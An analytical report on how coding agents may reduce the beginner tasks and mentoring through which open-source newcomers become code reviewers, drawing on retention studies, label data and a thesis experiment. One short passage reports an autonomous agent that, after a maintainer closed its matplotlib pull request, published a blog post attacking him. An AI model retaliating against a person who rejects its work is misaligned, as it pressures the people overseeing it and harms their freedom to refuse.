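# Coding agents and the training of human code reviewers

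## How open-source projects turn newcomers into reviewers

Small groups of people, many of them volunteers, run most open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. They accept changes from strangers and review each one before adding it. Many of them learned to review by submitting small fixes that somebody more experienced corrected. Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and test code over many steps with little or no human typing, can now produce those small fixes. If agents do the work that beginners learn from, there may later be too few people who can check the agents' work.

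The same skill matters inside the companies that build AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of each company's new code. They argue that a person who approves AI-written work without understanding it hasn't overseen it.

### From a first task to the right to review

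Dorota, a hypothetical newcomer, uses a free program that converts calendar files between formats. It crashes on any event that has no end time. She looks the program up on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and finds its repository (the project's files and their full history) and its list of issues, where users report bugs and ask for features. Somebody has already reported the crash. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, has labelled the report a "good first issue". Maintainers put that label on tasks they think suit a newcomer, though they had mixed success choosing such tasks even before coding agents. A newcomer is anyone making a first contribution to a given project, even a programmer with twenty years' experience elsewhere.

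A maintainer might leave a crash for a newcomer to fix, even if they could probably fix it themselves in ten minutes. Correcting the newcomer's attempt will take longer than that, so leaving the crash is only worthwhile if some newcomers come back.

Dorota copies the repository, finds the function that reads event times and adds three lines so that an event without an end time lasts one hour. She saves the change as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before the project merges it into the official code. The project's automatic tests all pass.

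A maintainer then reads the change and leaves three comments. The first asks for a test that fails without the fix, so that nobody reintroduces the bug later. The second points to an existing function that already handles missing times. In the third, the maintainer explains that the calendar standard gives such an event no duration and that two other programs rely on this one to follow the standard. Dorota couldn't have guessed either fact from the code in front of her, and her one-hour guess would have put wrong data into both programs without any error message. She rewrites the fix, and the maintainer approves and merges it.

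Many newcomers stop there, but Dorota takes another labelled issue, and later a harder one without a label. Over two years she sends in thirty pull requests, and the comments on them shift from how to word a commit message to whether a feature should exist. A newcomer who keeps contributing for years, as she has, is usually called a long-term contributor, though the threshold varies between studies. She also starts commenting on other people's pull requests, which GitHub normally allows anyone to do on a public project. The maintainers notice that her objections tend to be right, and eventually they give her write access to the repository. From then on, her approval counts. The following week she reviews a stranger's first pull request and asks for a test that fails without the fix.

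The reviewer pipeline is the sequence from a first contribution, through repeated reviewed work, to being trusted to review others. Some projects write the stages down. Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many machines, has separate ranks for members, reviewers and approvers. Many smaller projects have no written rule, and the maintainers decide when someone is ready.

### What review does besides catching bugs

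Dorota's first review caught a bug, but code review has other benefits, which a project could lose by handing the job to a tool that catches bugs equally well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists those that earlier research found: passing on knowledge, bringing in new people, keeping a team aware of what its members are changing, and governance, meaning control over what enters the code.

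Review mostly teaches things that no manual covers. Zarzycki (2026) writes in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* that human contributors pick up a project's norms through review, including which commands to run before submitting and when a change counts as finished. Coding agents often start a task without that history, so many projects now write their norms into instruction files for them. Zarzycki went through those files statement by statement and found that 74% of the directives came without a reason. By contrast, the most useful comment Dorota got was almost entirely a reason. An agent may do fine with only the rule, but a person who will later have to decide when the rule doesn't apply needs to know why it exists.

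Review also spreads knowledge of the code. After Dorota's fix, at least two people know how the program treats a missing end time, so the project keeps that knowledge if one of them leaves.

Maintainers also use a newcomer's reviewed work to decide whether to trust somebody they may never meet. Write access gives a person power over code that runs on other people's machines, and a long public record of reviewed work is often the best evidence available that they can be trusted with it, though it isn't proof. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years making ordinary, useful contributions and had become a maintainer that way.

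In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger called this kind of learning legitimate peripheral participation. Learners participate by doing real work that somebody will use. The work is peripheral because it is at the edge of what the group does, where a mistake does little harm. Their participation is legitimate because the group accepts that beginners have a right to be there and to take on more central work over time.

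One of their cases was the tailors' shops of Liberia. Apprentices began with finishing work, such as hems and buttons, then learned to sew, and learned to cut cloth last. This reverses the order in which a tailor makes a garment, and it delays expensive mistakes until the apprentice has handled many finished clothes. In a less successful case, some apprentice butchers in American supermarkets worked at a wrapping machine where they couldn't watch the skilled cutters, and they learned little about cutting meat. So learners need to see how experienced people work, as well as do small tasks. Open source makes this unusually easy, since Dorota can read years of old review discussions on almost any public project.

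Under the theory, an apprentice can start with any small, real job that gets him into the shop. If a machine sews on the buttons, he needs a different job, and whether he gets one depends on the shop.

### What coding agents do, and how widely people use them

Before coding agents, AI autocomplete tools such as early versions of GitHub Copilot suggested the next line or block while a programmer typed. The programmer still had to find the right file, decide what to change, accept or reject each suggestion, run the tests and answer the reviewer.

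*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. The model receives a task and outputs an action, such as searching the code, editing a file or running the tests. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs its next action, and the loop continues until it marks the task complete. Users can require approval for each sensitive step or let the agent run unattended, up to and including the pull request. On GitHub, users can assign an issue to some agents as they would to a person.

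An agent can take the same issue Dorota started from and produce the same pull request, but she got all of her practice from the work in between. The result is an agentic contribution, a pull request written wholly or mainly by a coding agent, whoever submits it. Dorota could submit one under her own name. Thirty merged pull requests used to be decent evidence that a person understood a project's code, but that evidence is weaker when an agent may have written all thirty.

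More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests that month, about six times the March number. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, GitHub counts a pull request if a detectable agent wrote the first draft, however many lines a person later changed, and it regards the result as a minimum.

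The 40% is probably too high for the projects a newcomer like Dorota would join, because GitHub's activity totals generally include companies' private code. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the public traces of agents, found them on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests in data as of December 1, though this is a small sample from a single moment. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 across about a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation counts as critical.

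Other researchers count projects instead of pull requests. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated from an early April 2026 analysis that 26% to 33% of about 128,000 older GitHub projects had used a coding agent. For nearly 13,000 projects created since late August 2025, the estimate was 72% to 76%, though a great many of these are themselves AI tools. In October, Zarzycki found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

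A project can count as an adopter after very little use of coding agents. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) covers 2,361 repositories over three months, and the typical one had one or two agentic pull requests. Heavy use is more common in newer projects. Among projects with agent files, Robbes and colleagues found that about 42% of the new ones showed signs of agent use in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 20% of the older ones.

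All of these counts miss some agent work, and nobody knows how much. Developers can switch off the marks agents leave. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several ways of finding commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, and identified 850,157. They found only 3.3% of those when they looked just for the agent's own account, which they describe as the signal most adoption studies rely on. A maintainer reading a pull request often cannot tell whether a person or an agent wrote it, either.

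A growing agent share doesn't show that people are leaving, either. GitHub's percentages imply about 90 million pull requests without a detected agent in March and up to 165 million in September. Undetected agents must account for some of that growth, but human activity could still have held steady or risen while its share shrank. Dilution is a fall in the human share caused only by agents doing more, while crowding out is a fall in the number of human newcomers, or in what they learn, because agents do the work. Only crowding out would damage the pipeline of new reviewers, and agents' percentage of pull requests can't distinguish it from dilution.

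### The erosion argument, claim by claim

People who worry about the pipeline tend to tell the story in one breath. It contains at least seven separate claims:

1. Beginner tasks vanish, because agents close the small issues before a newcomer gets to them.
2. Fewer newcomers come, since there is less for them to start on.
3. Maintainers teach less. Agentic contributions use up their reviewing time, and a careful comment may end up pasted into an agent instead of reaching a learner.
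4. The newcomers who do come learn less, because an agent writes the code they would otherwise have struggled with.
5. Reviewing agents' code does not make up the loss, so people who skipped the writing don't acquire the same judgment by checking.
6. Companies do not fill the gap by training junior programmers at their own expense.
7. Too few people end up able to review the code that needs reviewing.

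Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others, even though the order in which they are told makes each seem to follow from the one before. A project could run out of easy bugs and still attract newcomers who want a feature and have an agent to help them build it. The number of newcomers could hold steady while each learns half as much, and a study that only counted newcomers would miss the decline. Agents could also take over enough chores to give maintainers more time for teaching.

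Higher retention at a later stage can also offset a loss at an earlier one. Suppose a project gets 200 newcomers a year, 5% of them stay, and a fifth of those who stay become reviewers, so it gains two reviewers a year. If the number of newcomers halves and these rates hold, it gains one. But if most of the missing newcomers would have left after a single fix, it may still gain two.

Disproving one of these claims would not rule out a shortage of reviewers, because the pipeline can fail at several points. If maintainers stopped teaching, that alone could cause a shortage, even if many beginner tasks remained. The claims about reviewing and about companies are different, because each rules out a way to make up for such failures. If reviewing agents' code trains people as well as writing code did, or if companies train enough juniors themselves, open source could lose its beginner tasks and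 many of its newcomers without any shortage of reviewers.

The shortage also depends on how much code needs human judgment. AI reviewers that people had good reason to trust would reduce that amount. If agents triple it instead, two new reviewers a year may be too few, even in a project where Dorota's path hasn't changed.

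## What made newcomers stay before coding agents

Long before coding agents existed, most newcomers to open-source projects were already leaving early. Agents can reduce the supply of new reviewers only to the extent that beginner tasks and mentoring used to produce them. Researchers had already spent more than a decade studying how well those tasks and mentoring turned newcomers into reviewers.

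### How many stayed

*The First Issue Matters* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that only about 30% of people who try to join a project succeed in making a first contribution. Studies of retention start counting after that contribution, so their percentages exclude people who never made one.

Bao, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *A large scale study of long-time contributor prediction for GitHub projects*, studied contributors to 917 of the most popular projects on GitHub, using a snapshot from September 2017. They defined a long-time contributor as someone whose first and last commits were more than a year apart, then repeated the analysis with thresholds of two and three years. Each time they excluded anyone who had joined too recently to qualify. Hao and colleagues instead counted the later contributions of newcomers who had started by resolving an issue in one of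 777 projects. All those issues closed before 2024, so few if any involved a coding agent.

| What counts as staying | Newcomers counted | Share who stayed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one year between first and last commit | 75,046 | 12.3% | Bao and colleagues |
| More than two years | 49,352 | 8.0% | Bao and colleagues |
| More than three years | 26,698 | 5.9% | Bao and colleagues |
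| At least one further contribution | 45,865 | 47.6% | Hao and colleagues |
| At least ten further contributions | 45,865 | 11.5% | Hao and colleagues |

Two commits thirteen months apart are enough to meet Bao's definition. Neither team measured whether anyone learned to judge code, and ten typo corrections would count as ten contributions. Presumably only some of the people who stayed went on to review other people's work, so the share of newcomers who became reviewers was lower than any figure in the table.

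### Who did the beginner tasks

The "good first issue" label was supposed to improve these odds by giving newcomers somewhere to start. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *What are “Good First Issues”?*, a newcomer can usually pick up such a task without contacting anybody first or understanding the whole project.

In *A First Look at Good First Issues on GitHub*, Tan, Zhou and Sun (2020) examined 9,368 issues labelled for newcomers in 816 popular projects and surveyed newcomers and project members by email. The labelled issues usually took more days to resolve than ordinary ones, and newcomers did not resolve almost half of the labelled issues. Some delay is expected if maintainers hold a task for a beginner, but it's a poor result if no beginner takes the task. Problems identified in the study included unsuitable tasks, too few tasks, and wide variation in newcomers' skills.

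Other researchers got even lower figures. Alderliesten and Zaidman, in *An Initial Exploration of the “Good First Issue” Label for Newcomer Developers*, manually checked 858 labelled issues. Newcomers had done 279 and existing contributors 340, and the researchers found no pull request for the other 239. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, identified who solved 3,875 labelled issues. Only 1,020 of the solvers were newcomers, even though the researchers counted anyone with fewer than three commits in the project as one. That share is probably too low, because it covers only issues that a commit closed automatically, and they found that some newcomers don't know how to link their work to an issue.

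*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) found that newcomers took up about 27% of labelled issues in very popular projects. That share held steady from mid-2021 to mid-2025, even though maintainers began labelling fewer issues in 2024.

So experienced contributors were already doing a good share of the beginner tasks, and many tasks were not being done at all. An agent that closes a labelled issue today may be taking the task from a newcomer, but it could as easily be taking it from a regular contributor or doing a task that nobody would have done.

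Maintainers were also not very good at guessing what newcomers wanted to do. Alderliesten and Zaidman found that bug fixes made up 29% of labelled tasks but 21% of newcomers' first contributions, while documentation made up 19% of labelled tasks but 35% of first contributions. Refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, made up a fifth of labelled tasks but was among the least popular choices in their survey. Xiao, He and colleagues (2022) also describe a mismatch between how veterans and newcomers think. The documentation gap may depend on the sample, though. In *Analyzing First Contributions on GitHub*, Subramanian, Rehman and colleagues (2020) found that 47% of the first pull requests they classified fixed bugs, 35% added features and only 13% changed documentation.

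A suitable task helped newcomers get a first change accepted. Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024), in *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, collected 15 pieces of advice for newcomers from 16 earlier studies. They checked, in five large projects and 1,155 others on GitHub, whether changes that followed the advice were more likely to be accepted. In the busiest GitHub projects, a newcomer's pull request had 5.57 times the odds of acceptance if it addressed a labelled issue. In moderately active projects the odds were about double, and in quiet ones there was no clear difference. Bug fixes and changes that added few lines were also more likely to be accepted in most of the projects.

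Some of the advice stopped working once a person had a change accepted. On GitHub, simple changes had better odds of acceptance when they came from newcomers, while established contributors did better with more complex ones. In the busiest projects, a newcomer's documentation-only change had more than five times the odds of one with no documentation, but for everyone else documentation made practically no difference. Turzo and colleagues therefore tell newcomers to move on to harder work if they want to become long-term contributors. This advice is sensible and matches the order in which Lave and Wenger's tailors learned their trade, but the data behind it cover acceptance, not whether anybody stayed.

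### Whether help made people stay

An easy task removes only some of the barriers a newcomer faces. Igor Steinmacher and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found 15 barriers, which Tan and colleagues summarise under five headings: social interaction, newcomers' previous knowledge, finding a way to start, documentation, and technical hurdles. A label mostly helps with finding a way to start. Turzo and colleagues describe similar barriers, drawing on research that includes studies of one-time contributors, people with exactly one accepted change. The main barriers were a lack of support materials, a steep learning curve, unfriendly maintainers and slow feedback.

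A helpful maintainer could fix several of those, so Tan, Chen and colleagues looked at how much help newcomers got. They studied 48,402 closed good first issues from the projects that used the label most. An expert, meaning someone among the project's top 20% of contributors by commits over the previous year, took part in nearly 70% of them. Usually there was one expert, who left two comments. Half of the experts' replies to newcomers came within eight and a half hours, but a tenth took more than 56 days. In the accompanying survey, newcomers rated getting no response and not knowing how to start as their two hardest problems, though only 11 answered.

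The researchers counted every expert comment as mentoring, which is a generous label for two comments. Dorota's maintainer taught her a great deal in three, but a comment can also just thank somebody for their interest.

Labelled issues were more likely to be solved by a newcomer when an expert was involved, with about twice the odds if the researchers' model has the standard logistic form. Of the 1,020 newcomers who solved a labelled issue, 524 contributed again, but those who had an expert involved had about half the odds of returning as those who didn't.

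Tan and colleagues don't think that help drove newcomers away. They suspect that the newcomers who managed alone were already more capable or keener. Experts may also step in more often when somebody is struggling. Their model accounted for very little of the variation in who returned.

Hao and colleagues tested this more carefully. They counted only the comments that project members made before the newcomer opened a pull request, and they adjusted for the newcomer's account age, recent activity and past contributions. After these adjustments, retention was higher when members had commented more. The effect was modest, with the chance of staying varying by a few percentage points either side of the average. It was also among the study's more robust results, since an unmeasured factor would need a fairly strong link to both the comments and staying to explain it away.

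Even this isn't quite evidence for mentoring. Comments written before the pull request may have clarified the task for anyone who read them, or simply shown that somebody was paying attention to the issue. They don't include the line-by-line correction that comes afterwards, which is how Dorota learned about the calendar standard.

### McQuaid's objection to beginner tasks

Some maintainers doubted that projects should set tasks aside for newcomers. In *Issues With First Timer Issues*, Mike McQuaid, who maintains the Mac software installer Homebrew, criticises tasks that projects reserve for first-time contributors and explain in great detail, sometimes down to the exact text to change. He argues that leaving a known bug in place makes the software worse for its users. That might be worth it if every first-timer became a maintainer and fixed hundreds of bugs, but they don't.

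He also thinks people learn very little this way, and compares it to teaching golf by holding the ball above the hole. Programmers learn by breaking a problem down themselves and being confused for a while, so he would have beginners fix something that bothers them in software they already use, even if the project turns down their first attempt.

McQuaid argues from his own experience and offers no measurements of how fast anyone learns. The retention figures support his view of the benefits, since only about one newcomer in nine in Hao's data came back ten times. So does the most important complaint in Alderliesten and Zaidman's survey, which had 22 responses. Developers said they join a project because they have already found a problem in it, not for the sake of contributing.

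The best reply is that some beginners need to learn the procedure before they can learn anything else. A maintainer writing on a VMware blog describes pasting the exact code change into an issue so that a newcomer could concentrate on submitting a pull request. The golfer in McQuaid's analogy already knows how to get onto the course, but somebody who has never used GitHub may give up before reaching the interesting part of the problem.

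Writing these tasks has a benefit that McQuaid doesn't consider. Explaining a problem to the next beginner is a small step towards reviewing that beginner's work. Public Lab, an environmental science community, assigned first-timer issues to nearly 50 people in 20 days, and many of the people writing the issues had only just finished their own, according to the Google Open Source Blog (2019). Recent newcomers may also be good at writing them. Hao and colleagues found the highest retention for issues reported by people with moderate experience of the project, perhaps because long-standing contributors leave out things they no longer notice they know. However, the quick start at Public Lab doesn't mean that all of the nearly 50 people became long-term contributors.

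I don't think the two sides have the same beginner in mind, and Dorota sits somewhere between them.

Detailed instructions suit somebody who has never opened a pull request, while McQuaid's advice suits a programmer who already depends on the software. Dorota ran into the crash while using the software, and she could tell from the label that the maintainers would welcome a fix.

### Selection or training

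A newcomer who completes a task labelled for beginners may still be contributing three years later because she was committed enough to stay whatever she did first (selection), or because the task and the corrections gave her the skill and confidence to continue (training). If selection explains most retention, committed people will probably find another way in when the beginner tasks run out. But if training explains most of it, the project loses people who would have stayed after doing those tasks.

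*Who Will Become a Long-Term Contributor?* (2018) lists capacity, willingness and opportunity as influences on who stays. A beginner task provides opportunity, but newcomers bring much of their capacity and willingness with them.

Much of the evidence points to selection, meaning that the newcomers who stayed were already different when they joined. Bao and colleagues tried to predict who would stay from 63 features of newcomers, their first month and the projects they joined. The most important feature was the newcomer's number of GitHub followers on joining, which no task in that project could have influenced. The top ten also included the age of the newcomer's account and the number of commits in the first month, though the number of commits could reflect either enthusiasm or a good start.

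Other predictors are harder to attribute to either the project or the newcomer. Zhou and Mockus (2015), in *Who Will Stay in the FLOSS Community?*, studied the issue trackers of Mozilla and Gnome, two large open-source communities. According to Bao and colleagues, one important feature in the study's model was whether the project had dealt with a problem the newcomer reported. A project can choose to be responsive, so this predictor could reflect how it treats people. But capable newcomers probably also write reports that are easier to act on.

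The project itself seems to matter too. In Hao's predictive model, the most influential feature was the project's earlier record of keeping newcomers. The researchers couldn't adjust for enough differences between projects to say why. One possible reason is that employers pay some contributors to work on a project, which would keep them there however good or bad their first task was.

Hao's adjusted estimates come closest to separating selection from training, and they don't rule out a small effect from how a project handles a newcomer's first task. A better test, which none of these researchers ran, would randomly assign newcomers to different tasks or levels of feedback and follow them for several years.

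Even if selection explains who stayed, those people still had to learn to review. A determined newcomer whom nobody corrects could contribute for years, remain a poor reviewer, and still count as a success in every study here.

### How much could disappear

Labelled tasks brought in fairly few newcomers. They made up about 1.5% of issues in Alderliesten and Zaidman's sample. Hoshikawa's figures imply that newcomers took up about seven labelled issues a year per project that used the label, and those projects are among the most popular on GitHub. The 385 busiest projects in Turzo's sample had an average of about 680 newcomers over their recorded history. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that most newcomers started on unlabelled work. Agents would therefore do much more damage by fixing small bugs in general than by taking the labelled tasks.

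At Bao's rates, about 59 of every 1,000 people who make a first commit to a popular project will still be contributing more than three years later. Suppose half of the 1,000 started on small tasks that an agent would now do, and stayed at the same rate as everybody else. The project would lose about 30 of its 59 long-term contributors if none of that half found another starting point, and would lose nobody if they all did.

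The modest effects in Hao's study suggest that changing the first task would not much change retention among people who contribute. But removing beginner tasks could stop people from ever contributing, and retention studies can't measure that because they include only people who made a first contribution. Users who run into a bug and want to fix it themselves could still take McQuaid's route. Nobody knows how many of the people who started on a small task would have taken that route instead.

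A loss of this kind would also be slow to appear, because someone who first contributes in December 2026 can't count as a three-year contributor until the end of 2029.

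## What agents do to the supply of beginner tasks

The supply of beginner tasks can change much faster than the number of long-term contributors. A project can lose such a task in three ways. A stranger's agent could have submitted a fix for the calendar crash before Dorota saw the issue. The maintainers could have stopped using the "good first issue" label because it attracted unwanted submissions. The crash would still have been there for Dorota to fix, but she would have had no sign that they'd welcome her attempt. Or the maintainer who was saving the crash for a newcomer could have given it to an agent instead.

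Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. A project can turn away a stranger's pull request if somebody spots it, and Dorota could still run into an unlabelled bug while using the program, but she can't fix a bug that the maintainers have already fixed.

### Agents sent by strangers

The label makes beginner tasks easy to find, for software as well as for people. Anyone can search GitHub for it, and several websites collect the labelled issues. One, *Find good first issues on GitHub*, lists about 235,000 issues and reports 1,700 new ones in a day.

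The blog post *No Good First Issues* describes the effect on a very small project. Its developer had labelled a few issues for friends who were learning Python. About four minutes later, an unknown account copied the repository, and within another five minutes it opened a pull request with 425 lines of new tests. The tests used the database in a way that is common in tutorials but wouldn't work in this program. The account was running a bot that searched GitHub for recent issues with the label, and it had copied more than 160 repositories in three days. Although the code it submitted was useless, the developer has stopped using the label.

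In February 2026, an agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, in response to a "good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project was keeping the issue for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had previously dealt only with people pasting in AI output, and that fully autonomous agents had begun to appear in the preceding weeks.

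Neither of those pull requests succeeded, but agents are better at beginner tasks than the two stories suggest. For *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sabău (2026) submitted 90 agent-written pull requests to 45 active projects between January and March 2026, each addressing a real “good first issue”. Sabău gave GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the text of the issue and any discussion below it. The agent wrote the change, ran the relevant tests and drafted the description. Sabău approved its commands, checked the result and discarded any change that looked like a hallucination. If a maintainer asked for improvements, Sabău passed the comments back to the agent.

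A third of the pull requests went to projects that had instruction files for agents. Sabău disclosed the use of AI in only half of the rest.

| Instruction files for agents? | AI use disclosed? | Merged | No activity for 30 days | Closed by a maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 16 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 6 | 6 |
| No | No | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 8 | 6 |

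Most of the failures came from silence. The last row adds up to 31 because the thesis's counts differ by one, a discrepancy too small to matter. Its text gives 45 unmerged pull requests, 29 of them silent, while its tables of rejection reasons add up to 46 and 30.

The projects with instruction files accepted the fewest pull requests, which is odd because they had already made arrangements for agents. I wouldn't read much into this, though. Sabău made three comparisons between groups without correcting for the number of tests, and only one was statistically significant. Each project also received two of the pull requests, so the results weren't fully independent. And the projects with instruction files had been getting, on average, about three times as many pull requests as the others, so their maintainers may just have had less time.

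The experiment is better evidence of what agents can do. Maintainers merged about three-quarters of the pull requests they made a decision on, and they closed only one because it didn't solve the issue. Many of the merged ones needed corrections first, and some of those that maintainers didn't respond to may have been bad. One maintainer closed two related pull requests because the replies to questions about the design were just more code. Still, GitHub had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Copilot before the experiment ended, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

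Sabău's results don't show whether any newcomer missed out. The experiment used only issues that had no linked pull request, and it could not track people who might have wanted one later. At the 27% take-up that Hoshikawa and colleagues found in very popular projects, newcomers would otherwise have attempted about 12 of the 45 tasks for which the agent's changes were merged. The other 33 would have gone to regular contributors or to nobody. The real number may well be lower than 12, because some of these issues had probably been open for months without anyone starting on them.

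The silent pull requests might also have kept newcomers away from tasks, even if the agents never finished them. Sabău skipped issues that already had a pull request, assuming that somebody was working on them, and a considerate newcomer would do the same.

### Why projects stop labelling

Maintainers have to spend time even on obviously bad pull requests, so a newcomer label that attracts a lot of them may not be worth keeping. Hoshikawa and colleagues looked for changes in labelling from July 2021 to June 2025. They started with the 50 most-starred GitHub repositories that were consistently active and removed those that weren't software projects or had no issue tracker, which left 37. These projects received 406,826 issues in that time, 3,300 of them labelled for newcomers. The researchers also collected 1,117 pull requests in which first-time contributors to a project tackled a labelled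 issue.

The labelled share of issues was steady until January 2024 and then dropped by nearly a third, from an average of 0.91% to an average of 0.63%. Maintainers sometimes label an issue weeks after it opens, which could make the share look too low among the newest issues, but adjusting for this delay barely changed the result.

Newcomers kept taking up the remaining labelled issues at a steady rate, but they succeeded less often. Maintainers merged 61.9% of newcomers' pull requests in the year to June 2023 and 42.2% in the year to June 2025. In the later year, 27 pull requests were still open when the researchers collected their data, and they counted all of these as failures. Even if maintainers eventually merged every one, the rate would be 52.8%, still a clear drop.

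The number of attempts fell much less than the success rate. Among the pull requests that the researchers could sort by type of task, there were 297 attempts in the year to June 2023 and 254 in the year to June 2025. The merge rates imply that successful attempts fell from about 180 to about 100. In these projects, then, newcomers lost more because maintainers didn't merge their work than because they couldn't find a labelled task.

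The trend also varied a lot between projects. Seven of the 37 projects never used the label. Of the other 30, labelling fell in seven, rose in two and showed no clear trend in 21. A project's age, popularity, programming language and number of issues didn't explain the direction of its trend. The overall decline remained after the researchers removed the five projects with the largest falls, so it wasn't caused by a few extreme cases.

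Two of the seven declining projects had visible trouble with spam. The video downloader yt-dlp introduced protections against it in August 2024, and its labelling then dropped sharply. The game engine Godot labelled nothing for 17 months. During that time, its maintainers changed their contribution guidelines to reduce spam, and they later resumed labelling. But Next.js, a framework for building websites, also labelled less, and its documentation showed no change that might explain why.

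Hoshikawa and colleagues suspect, from what they call anecdotal evidence, that low-quality or AI-generated submissions discouraged some maintainers from using the label. They didn't measure how many of the pull requests involved AI. Newcomers' descriptions got much longer from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, so some people were probably using it to write them. But that doesn't explain why maintainers merged less, because merged and unmerged pull requests had descriptions of similar length. Busier maintainers or stricter standards could also have caused the fall. The cause can't have affected every kind of task equally, because the merge rate for new features stayed at about 54% throughout.

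Coding agents in particular are an unlikely cause of the drop in labelling. The drop began in January 2024, more than a year before Anthropic released Claude Code. The study ends in June 2025, before most of the growth in agent use and well before autonomous agents started sending pull requests to matplotlib, so we can't use it to judge how that growth affected beginner tasks.

Maintainers have given clearer reasons in more recent discussions. Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, deleted its "good first issues" label in May 2026. The developer achow101 (2026), in *[rfc] Remove good first issues label and template* proposed deleting it because it was attracting "slop PRs". The project had removed the label from many issues in February, and the issues that had been drawing several bad pull requests each then stopped getting new ones. When another developer asked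 whether the spam would move to other issues, achow101 conceded that the improvement might be a coincidence.

OpenStreetMap, the free map of the world, had already tried something similar. According to Nguyễn (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, the maintainers of its map editor, iD, noticed newcomers taking labelled issues within hours, too quickly for people who had sought out the project. They traced this to at least one website that had turned good first issues across GitHub into a game. In 2025 they renamed the label "new contributor opportunity", and people began taking fewer of those issues. Nguyễn concludes that the old name had attracted people. Unwanted pull requests kept coming, but they now seemed to be aimed at recently updated issues.

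Nguyễn gives no counts, but renaming the label seems to have put off people who had been taking these tasks. This suggests that not many of them were interested in iD, since the new name meant much the same as the old one. The change may also have kept out some real newcomers, because the websites that list beginner issues would no longer have pointed them to the project.

Label spam is also older than coding agents. In August 2020, MarcoFalke stopped one of Bitcoin Core's issue templates from adding the label automatically, to reduce spam (*doc*, 2020). In *What does it mean to be a project that is welcoming*, a discussion among scientific Python developers, someone involved in NumPy and SciPy complains that such labels have caused trouble for years. This developer also suspects, but cannot prove, that people who start with a labelled issue are less likely to become maintainers.

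Agents make an old problem worse, and some projects have responded by dropping their labels for beginner tasks, which weren't working well anyway. Bitcoin Core deleted one it had barely used since 2023. One objector in the thread about the deletion pointed out that newcomers can no longer find something to work on without asking somebody first. Supporters of the deletion would rather have newcomers start by reviewing other people's changes.

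### Maintainers who delegate the small jobs

fjahr went further than the others in the Bitcoin Core thread. He expected agents to take any good first issue immediately, without a person looking at the code, and to produce changes that take longer to review than a beginner's would. So he thought it more efficient for experienced contributors to fix such issues as soon as they see them, with or without AI.

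Assigning a bug to an agent is a sensible way for a maintainer to get it fixed, and it could remove far more beginner tasks than strangers' agents do. Maintainers may ignore a stranger's pull request, as Sabău found, but when they assign a bug to an agent themselves, they have already decided to have it fixed.

Agents also increase the time a maintainer gives up by leaving a task for a beginner. Dorota's maintainer left a ten-minute fix for a newcomer in the hope that she'd come back. Suppose an agent reduces the maintainer's share of the work to two minutes of reading. Helping a beginner through the fix still takes as long as before, which is now many times longer than using the agent. Meanwhile, the program keeps crashing for everybody else. McQuaid objected to reserved tasks for this reason even when maintainers would otherwise have fixed them by hand.

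The issues that maintainers prepare most carefully for newcomers may be the easiest to give to coding agents. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) summarises GitHub's advice on writing issues for its agent: describe the problem clearly, state what a finished solution must do, point to the relevant files and keep the task well defined. Much the same advice would help a newcomer, so once a maintainer has written an issue this way for one, giving it to an agent takes almost no further effort.

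Some projects already use their issues as tasks for agents. The programmer Armin Ronacher, who works on the coding agent Pi, writes that he and his colleagues also use issue descriptions as prompts, asking the agent to reproduce the problem and propose a fix. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a workflow built around a label called "ai-fix-requested", the equivalent for agents of a "good first issue" label. When somebody assigns Copilot to an issue with that label, the workflow marks the issue as accepted.

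The same study describes a revision to agents' instructions that more clearly separated tasks for agents from cases that need domain expertise. This division seems reasonable, but it leaves people with the tasks that newcomers are least prepared for. The calendar crash would be hard to classify, because it looked like a three-line fix until somebody mentioned the calendar standard.

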